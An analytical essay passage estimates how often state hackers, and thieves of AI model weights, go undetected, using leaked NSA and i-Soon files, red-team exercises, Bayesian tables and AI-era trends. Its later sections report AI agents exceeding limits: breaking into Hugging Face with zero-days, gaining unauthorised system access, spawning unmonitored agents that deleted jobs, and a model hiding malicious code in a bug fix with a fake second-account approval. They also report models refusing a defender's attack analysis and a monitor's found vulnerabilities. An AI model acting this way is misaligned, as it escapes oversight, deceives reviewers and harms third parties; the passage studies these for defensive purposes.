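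The list has another weakness as a validation sample, because it contains only groups the NSA had noticed. A group that could hide from the NSA and every security company would be left out of the calculation entirely, as it would be in capture-recapture across several discoverers. The NSA may also have written some signatures after reading public reports. Both effects would make the publicly known share look too high.

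### From groups to compromises

One victim's discovery is enough to expose a group, as it was for the broad operations in the earlier example, so the share of groups that are known is higher than the share of compromises. If a group has v victims, and each independently has a chance p of exposing it:

chance that the group is known = 1 − (1 − p)^v

Suppose every group on the list had 30 victims. Then p would be 0.7% if 20% of the groups were known, and about 10% if 96% were known. These figures show that a long list of famous hacking groups is compatible with a low chance of detection at any one firm. They are not estimates, because the real numbers of victims are uncertain and must have varied a great deal.

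The list also mixes attackers of different tiers. It includes the makers of Stuxnet, but also Nazar, which relied on old commercial software and apparently targeted people in Iran. Nazar did not seem especially advanced, yet it went unidentified for years. Security companies may have had few customers where it operated, so an unmatched signature is not necessarily the work of a top-tier team.

A separate list in the same files had an entry for fast16, and SentinelOne explained that entry only nine years after the leak. An entry that researchers cannot match today may therefore still turn out to refer to an important operation.

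### A contractor's files

In February 2024 somebody posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that did hacking work for government agencies. The files included employees' messages, sales material and the names of organisations that the company had apparently targeted or broken into. The names make these files more useful for measuring detection than a count of 231 operations alone.

The leaked i-Soon files still do not show what share of intrusions victims detected. An analyst would have to separate real compromises from planned ones and from sales talk, then ask each victim whether it had found the intruder before February 2024. Earlier press reports would not be enough, because a victim may have known and kept quiet. i-Soon was also a commercial contractor, so the results would apply more to OC3 or OC4 operations than to OC5.

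Even a short list could be valuable if it were good. Suppose a leak from a top-tier agency named 40 compromised firms, and 2 of them had already discovered the intrusion. The estimate of p would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 17%. If 0.2 top-tier compromises per 1,000 firm-years were known, the total rate would be between about 1.2 and 33 per 1,000 firm-years. That range is wide, but the known intrusions alone could not provide any upper limit. The real uncertainty would be greater, because one agency's intrusions tend to use similar methods and so succeed or fail together.

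Governments may already have records like this. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* describes how the NSA broke into a Chinese group's computers and obtained its tools and information about its future targets. An agency with such access could list the group's actual victims and check how many had noticed anything before the agency warned them. But it could do this only for groups it had managed to penetrate. The best teams probably protect their own networks better, so they would be less likely to appear in the sample.

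### Whose secrets leak

Guerrero-Saade (2019) notes in *King of the Hill* that some of the best-organised attackers have had more internal material leaked than others. Much of that material comes from US agencies, which have top-tier capabilities. That makes it useful, because most other evidence is about weaker attackers. But American AI developers worry about other states, which may operate differently.

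Guerrero-Saade argues that legal and political limits affect Western agencies' tools. Some of their malware stops working on a set date, and some versions of Stuxnet would spread from a USB stick to only three computers before deleting themselves. These features leave fewer places where defenders could find the malware, so a detection share based on US operations might be too low for a less careful state.

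There could also be an error in the opposite direction, because an agency that cannot keep its documents secret may be worse at keeping its operations secret. I would not put much weight on this when the source is an insider, because an employee can leak documents about operations that left no trace at the victim. But it is a serious concern when outsiders stole the files, since an agency that is easy to break into may be careless in other ways.

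### Artificial signals in astronomy

Astronomers measure detection without needing anything like a leak. A planet passing in front of its star makes the star look slightly dimmer, and a search program looks for these dips in long records of brightness. To learn how many planets the program misses, astronomers add artificial dips to real records and run the search as usual. The share of artificial dips that the program finds is its detection probability.

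Astronomers repeat this with deep and shallow dips, and with planets that pass often or rarely. The resulting detection curve gives the chance of finding each kind of planet. If a search recovers 300 of 1,000 artificial signals of one kind, the detection probability is 30%, give or take about three percentage points. They can then correct their count of real planets of that kind.

The method works because the artificial signals closely resemble real ones. A planet's size and orbit determine the shape of the dip in starlight. Intruders, unlike planets, try to avoid detection, so someone who plants an artificial intrusion has to guess how a real intruder would behave, and the guess is least reliable for attackers whom nobody has caught.

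### Two exercises by CISA

The equivalent for intrusions is a red-team exercise, in which an authorised team breaks into an organisation to test its defences. The organiser knows the compromise happened, so it can check whether the defenders noticed.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran such an exercise at a large federal agency in 2023, imitating a skilled state attacker and giving the defenders no notice. The defenders did not notice CISA's team during the first phase. According to SecurityWeek, the agency's security centre still had not identified the compromise when CISA told it after five months.

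Skill may not have been the main reason the team went undetected. After reaching its initial goals, the team imitated less sophisticated attackers to attract the defenders' attention, and the defenders still missed it. The team had also left its logs in place, which a careful state attacker might not do. The exercise is therefore better evidence that this agency's monitoring was weak than that state attackers are especially hard to find.

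CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another exercise, which ran for about three months at the request of a critical infrastructure organisation. A news summary, *CISA Completes Red Team Assessment for U.S. Infrastructure Organization* (2024), reports that the organisation detected some of the activity but did not respond effectively. Whether this counts as a detection depends on the definition, because an alert that nobody follows up would not put a compromise in the record.

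An exercise of a few months also measures only early detection, while p includes everything discovered by the date of analysis. If defenders have an 8% chance of finding an intruder each month, the intruder has a 66% chance of going unnoticed for five months but only a 14% chance of going unnoticed for two years. Early detection may be the only kind that matters, though, when a thief copies the weights and leaves within weeks.

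### How many exercises would be enough

The rule of three is too rough for fewer than about 30 trials. If defenders notice none of n independent exercises, the exact upper 95% limit is the value of p at which:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Exercises, none noticed | Upper 95% limit on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Ten exercises without a detection would still be compatible with defenders catching a quarter of such intruders. The two CISA exercises establish almost nothing about p. If neither counts as a detection, the upper limit is 78%, and if one does, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

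Measuring a detection probability of 5% to within two percentage points would take about 450 exercises, which is too expensive unless AI agents make them much cheaper. Repeating the exercise at one firm would not solve the problem, because the results would describe only that firm's defences, not those of the other 99.

Published exercises may not be typical either. CISA publishes them so that other organisations can learn from mistakes, and an exercise where the defenders caught the team on the first day would offer fewer lessons. Organisations that ask for a test may also differ from those that don't. A fair sample would require choosing organisations at random and publishing every result.

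### Can a hired team stand in for a state?

Guerrero-Saade is sceptical of what he calls "attack mimicry". He argues that red teaming has misled people about espionage by making real operations seem as simple as arranged tests. A hired team works for a few months under agreed rules, with far less staff, time and access than an OC5 operation.

These differences suggest that a hired team is easier to notice than a top-tier state. If so, the team's detection probability is an upper bound on the top tier's, which is what the floor on the top-tier rate requires. If defenders notice 3 of 30 exercises at technology firms, the estimated detection probability is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%. With the top of that range, the floor in the running example is 0.2 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.7 compromises per 1,000 firm-years. With 30 detections in 300 exercises, the interval would narrow to about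 7% to 14%, and the floor would rise to about 1.4, compared with the example's true rate of 4.

An exercise leaves out tips from intelligence services and from other victims of the same campaign. In the earlier example, intelligence tips alone raised detection of top-tier intruders from 5% to 29%, so the detection rate in an exercise might not be an upper bound on the rate for a government's secret records.

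The exercise also has to include a simulated theft. A team that stops after gaining access cannot show whether defenders would notice someone copying terabytes of model weights. The team could copy a harmless file of the same size in place of the weights, which would test the monitoring that RAND expects to help most.

The closest substitute for a top-tier attacker would be a top-tier agency from a friendly state. It could test its own country's AI developers with the people and methods it uses abroad. It would probably hold back its best tools, because a defender who noticed one could expose it and spoil real operations. Even so, its tests would be much closer to a top-tier attack than any a commercial team could run.

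## What the absence of a known theft says about AI developers' weights

A company that wants to know whether a state has already copied its model weights may have little evidence beyond the absence of a known theft. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights. It described theft by a state as a danger but named no confirmed case. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a theft would be to become known, and past incidents at AI companies give some indication of this.

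### Intrusions and misuse at AI companies

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology and stole details about the design of its AI systems. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach from press reports in 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). A list of publicly known compromises compiled at the end of 2023 would therefore have omitted it.

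In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and for about two of them included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The public found out four months later, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

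The contractors were probably not elite hackers, yet Anthropic needed a tip to find them. But they worked through a vendor's systems, which Anthropic may watch less closely than its own network, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would miss someone copying its weights.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used zero-days to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the attack. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, which probably made the attack harder to hide.

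The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment. The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed none of the three incidents until this review.

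Hugging Face detected an attack that used zero-days, while Anthropic missed three that did not. We would expect the reverse if detection depended only on the attackers' technical skill. But the cases differ because Hugging Face was defending its own network, while Anthropic failed to notice what its models did to other people's networks.

Anthropic's review also produced a validation sample of three incidents, none of which had been detected before the review. If the incidents were independent, the upper 95% limit on the detection probability would be 63%. But they shared a faulty test environment, so they were not independent, and the sample constrains the detection probability even less.

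None of these incidents is a known state operation. This is unsurprising because there are few leading AI developers, and they have been important targets for only a few years. Five developers over four years make 20 firm-years. At the top-tier rate in the running example, they would suffer 0.08 compromises on average, of which 0.004 would become known. If states broke into AI developers 50 times as often as into the example's technology firms, the averages would rise to 4 compromises and 0.2 known ones, with still an 82% chance of no known case.

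### Extraction that developers can see

The best-documented method Chinese companies have used to extract capabilities from American models is distillation, which does not involve breaking in. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI said that AI companies based in China were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

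Distillation is easier to observe than weight theft because it takes many requests, all of which pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gains a real improvement in areas such as coding or cyber-offence, according to a summary of its risk report in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Attackers can spread the requests over many accounts, but the developer can still search for them. A thief needs to copy the weights only once and can do so without querying the model.

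Most publicly known cases would therefore be distillation even if weight theft were just as common. The advisory is good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but it is no evidence that their government has refrained from stealing the weights.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence that no theft has taken place, since a company with stolen weights would have no need to distil the same model. But the campaigns involve companies, and an intelligence agency might steal weights for its own use without telling any company, because every additional user makes a leak more likely. A company might also distil one American developer's model while a state has stolen the weights of another's.

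### Protection against states

The security reviews that became public on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, which is not meant to stop OC4 or OC5 operations. The Financial Times report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that level 3 is well below what a developer needs to defend against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their statements about the risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports both comments.

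Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outside reviewer could miss protections that Anthropic keeps secret, though the reviewer could equally miss weaknesses.

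The objection does little to weaken the main conclusion, because Anthropic had said something similar. Its August risk report describes protections intended to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. As rud.is recounts, the protections explicitly do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws into a new method of attack. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these groups.

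"Out of scope" means that Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop these attackers. It may still have defences against them, and the term does not imply that it expects them to succeed. Whether an attack is out of scope also depends partly on the method. A state team that logged in with a stolen password might face defences meant for criminals, and its budget would not help it much if those defences worked.

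Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. Its computing is spreading across providers whose security varies, and AI is improving faster than defences are. Its measures against distillation and misuse also make theft more attractive, because a state that can no longer get useful answers through ordinary accounts has more reason to want the weights.

These statements and reviews are mainly about prevention, so they are better evidence of how often a top-tier operation would succeed than of whether anyone would notice it. They are a reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance that weights have already been stolen, before taking into account that no theft is known.

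### What silence is worth

Suppose that, before considering whether any theft has come to light, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has already stolen a particular developer's weights. This prior is only an illustration. If p is the chance that such a theft would have become known by now, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of a past theft, given silence = prior × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − prior × p)

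The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and stayed hidden. The denominator is the chance that no theft is known, whether or not one happened. With p at 60%, the result is 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or 4.3%. With p at 5%, it is 0.095 ÷ 0.995, or 9.5%.

| Detection probability | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 48.7% |

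In the last row, the absence of a known theft barely changes anyone's estimate. An optimist who began at 1% and a pessimist who began at 50% will still disagree by a factor of about 50, and neither can use that absence to persuade the other.

The relevant p is also lower than the chance of noticing an intruder. For the public to know about a theft, the developer has to find the intruder, establish that the weights left the network, and tell someone. If the chances of these steps are 30%, 50% and 50%, p is only 7.5%, and the lack of a publicly known theft lowers a 10% prior to 9.3%. The developer's own managers don't depend on the last step, so their p is 15%, and knowing of no theft lowers their estimate from 10% to 8.6%.

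Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 included the exfiltration of model weights in its definition of a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). A legal duty to report such incidents would make the absence of public reports more informative, but only about thefts that the developer had discovered.

The absence of a known theft would be stronger evidence that none had happened if thieves had to steal repeatedly. Developers release new models every few months, and a state that wanted to keep up might steal several of them. If any such state would have stolen five times, and each theft had an independent 5% chance of becoming known, the chance that none became known would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the estimate would fall to 7.9%. The thefts would probably not be independent, though. A team that keeps the same hidden access for two years and uses it five times gives defenders fewer new chances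 to detect it than a team that breaks in five times.

### Another quiet year

In the running example, the estimated chance of a past theft hardly falls as years pass without one coming to light, because most top-tier intrusions that are ever discovered are discovered early. The monthly chances given earlier were 1% for discovery and 19% for the loss of the last traces. If any theft happened just before the first year began, a first year without a discovery lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.58%, and a second lowers it to 9.55%.

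Meanwhile, the developer has faced another year of attacks. If the chance of a new theft during the second year is 1%, the chance that a theft has happened by the end of it is about 10.4%. This is higher than at the start of the year, even though no theft was detected, because a new theft would probably have gone undetected too.

Good evidence about monitoring would change the estimate much more. If an analyst learned that p had been 60% all along rather than 5%, the same absence of a known theft would lower the estimate from 9.5% to 4.3%. The drop would be smaller if monitoring had improved only recently, because a system installed last year cannot have caught a thief who left two years ago. If half of the 10% prior belongs to the period before the improvement, the estimate falls only to 7.0%.

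Some controls raise the chance of detection by slowing the thief down. rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic uses, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them out in about four and a half hours. With outgoing traffic limited to ten megabits per second, it would take 18 days. If defenders had a 1% chance per day of noticing the transfer, the limit would raise their chance of catching it from about 0.2% to 17%. A thief could shorten or avoid the delay by compressing the weights, finding a route without the limit or carrying out a storage device.

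Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public report and did not identify which six. Keeping the caveats secret may well make the weights safer, but it also prevents the public from working out what it can infer from the absence of a known theft.

The failures Anthropic did disclose suggest that some of its monitoring has gaps. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that no monitoring covered. People noticed because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which someone copying weights would not do. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI models and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Both cases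 concern the supervision of AI models rather than of human intruders, so they are only indirect evidence about p for a state.

An exercise that targeted the weights themselves would be more useful, especially if the testers had inside access and published how often defenders noticed them. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems. He wanted them to assess models and safety measures, but the same access could allow a simulated theft. In October 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. The prototype cannot detect a real intruder, but it may help the company estimate what better monitoring would cost.

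### Clues outside the network

A developer can also raise p without improving its own computer network, by looking for signs that somebody else has its model. For example, it could train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then put that question to suspicious models abroad. A stolen copy should give the same answer unless the thief has found and removed this marker.

Suppose such a search, together with tips from intelligence services, would independently reveal 20% of thefts. Defenders find 5%, so p would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. The absence of a known theft would then lower a 10% prior to 7.8%. This is still not very reassuring, but it is a larger reduction than decades of further waiting would produce.

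Distillation makes it harder to tell from a rival's model whether the original's weights were stolen. The rival's model may have picked up the original's turns of phrase, or even its unusual mistakes, by training on its answers. A useful marker would have to be something ordinary users never see, so that it could not spread through transcripts. Even then, outsiders could not test for the marker if a state used the stolen model only on a secret network.

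Developers are also trying to get better information about the attackers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The article also quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider, who thinks states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers may know what to look for and whom to ask. If so, p rises for the attackers whom ordinary monitoring is least likely to catch, but nobody knows by how much.

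Some attackers use AI companies' models, which gives those companies information that most victims lack. In a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes stopping attackers who used Claude and passing what it learned to the authorities and other companies. An attacker who removes every trace from the victim's systems may still leave a record of the whole operation with an AI provider. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and a top-tier team would presumably do so.

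### Attackers with AI

All these estimates of p come, directly or by analogy, from past attackers. The detection curve assumes that operations with more people, time and money are harder to detect. AI weakens this connection by supplying skills that attackers used to have to hire people for.

One early example was an espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to China, in which human operators had Claude do much of the work. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. An OC3 operation has about that many staff. The campaign still needed a human operator to review Claude's work before it went on to the next stage.

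More recent models have attacked real targets on their own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to rud.is, models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix and using a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

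These runs do not show what an amateur could do with an ordinary account, because the institute ran Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access, as Anthropic notes. The model also picked the wrong project to attack. But a team's small size is no longer a reliable sign of limited skill, at least if the team can get a capable model without safeguards.

The detection curve depends on how often defenders would notice such a model. Hiding code in a bug fix is a form of stealth, so AI can also supply some stealth, but 19 actions are too few to show how well it works. An AI that tries a thousand things a minute could be both very skilled and very noisy. The Hugging Face attack, with its zero-days and hundreds of agents, may have been an example.

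Artex, an AI hacking tool, shows how AI could make intrusions either easier or harder to detect. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used it to break into systems at several agencies, including an unclassified system for intelligence analysis and the FBI's national database of criminal records. According to *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a Chinese engineer released Artex as open-source software in the summer of 2026 so that organisations could test their own security, and others adapted it to automate attacks.

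An open-source tool is likely to behave in similar ways at each victim, so a defender who has seen it once may recognise it elsewhere. That makes its users easier to detect than ProjectSauron's operators, who built new components for every target. But AI makes new components cheaper to write, so a criminal group could soon have custom tools for each victim. Kaspersky once took such tools as a sign of several specialist teams and a budget in the millions. States won't necessarily be slower to benefit. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow as saying that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools.

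Tier labels will also become less reliable. Analysts often treat a zero-day or a custom tool as a sign of a state, and Anthropic now lists sophisticated attacks by unsophisticated actors as a trend. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses. Suppose analysts mistake 1 in 10 of the running example's 27 known criminal and ordinary state compromises for top-tier work. The record would then contain 2.9 supposed top-tier cases on average, and dividing by the 5% detection rate would give an estimate of 58 top-tier compromises instead of 4.

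### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use the same technology. During the July attack, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models for help, but the models refused because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. Michigan Public reports that the company then turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The case shows that defenders want AI during an attack, though Hugging Face had detected this one before it asked for help.

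Anthropic's experience is closer to what a detection curve measures. According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attackers who used stolen accounts or API keys against the accounts' owners, but only by looking across many requests over time, because no single request looked harmful. AI makes this kind of search practical because it can read far more logs than human analysts can. AI could also search old logs, if they still exist, for intrusions that everyone missed, which would raise p for past thefts.

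Nobody yet knows whether AI will help intruders or defenders more. An analyst can see how much the answer matters by comparing two cases, one in which AI triples the odds of detection for every tier of intruder and one in which it cuts them to a third.

| Tier | Past detection | If defenders gain | If attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 60% | 82% | 33% |
| Ordinary state | 30% | 56% | 13% |
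| Top tier | 5% | 14% | 1.7% |

Using the old curve to count compromises would be a serious mistake. An analyst who kept dividing the average number of known top-tier cases by the old curve's 5% would estimate 11 compromises if defenders had gained an advantage, or 1.4 if attackers had, when the true number was still 4.

Whether attackers or defenders have gained makes surprisingly little difference to what a developer can infer from the absence of a known theft of its weights. With a 10% prior, the chance of a past theft is 8.8% if defenders have gained and 9.8% if attackers have. Even a threefold improvement in the odds of detection leaves most thefts by the most capable intruders undetected, so detection would have to be much better before the absence of a known theft could reassure a developer.
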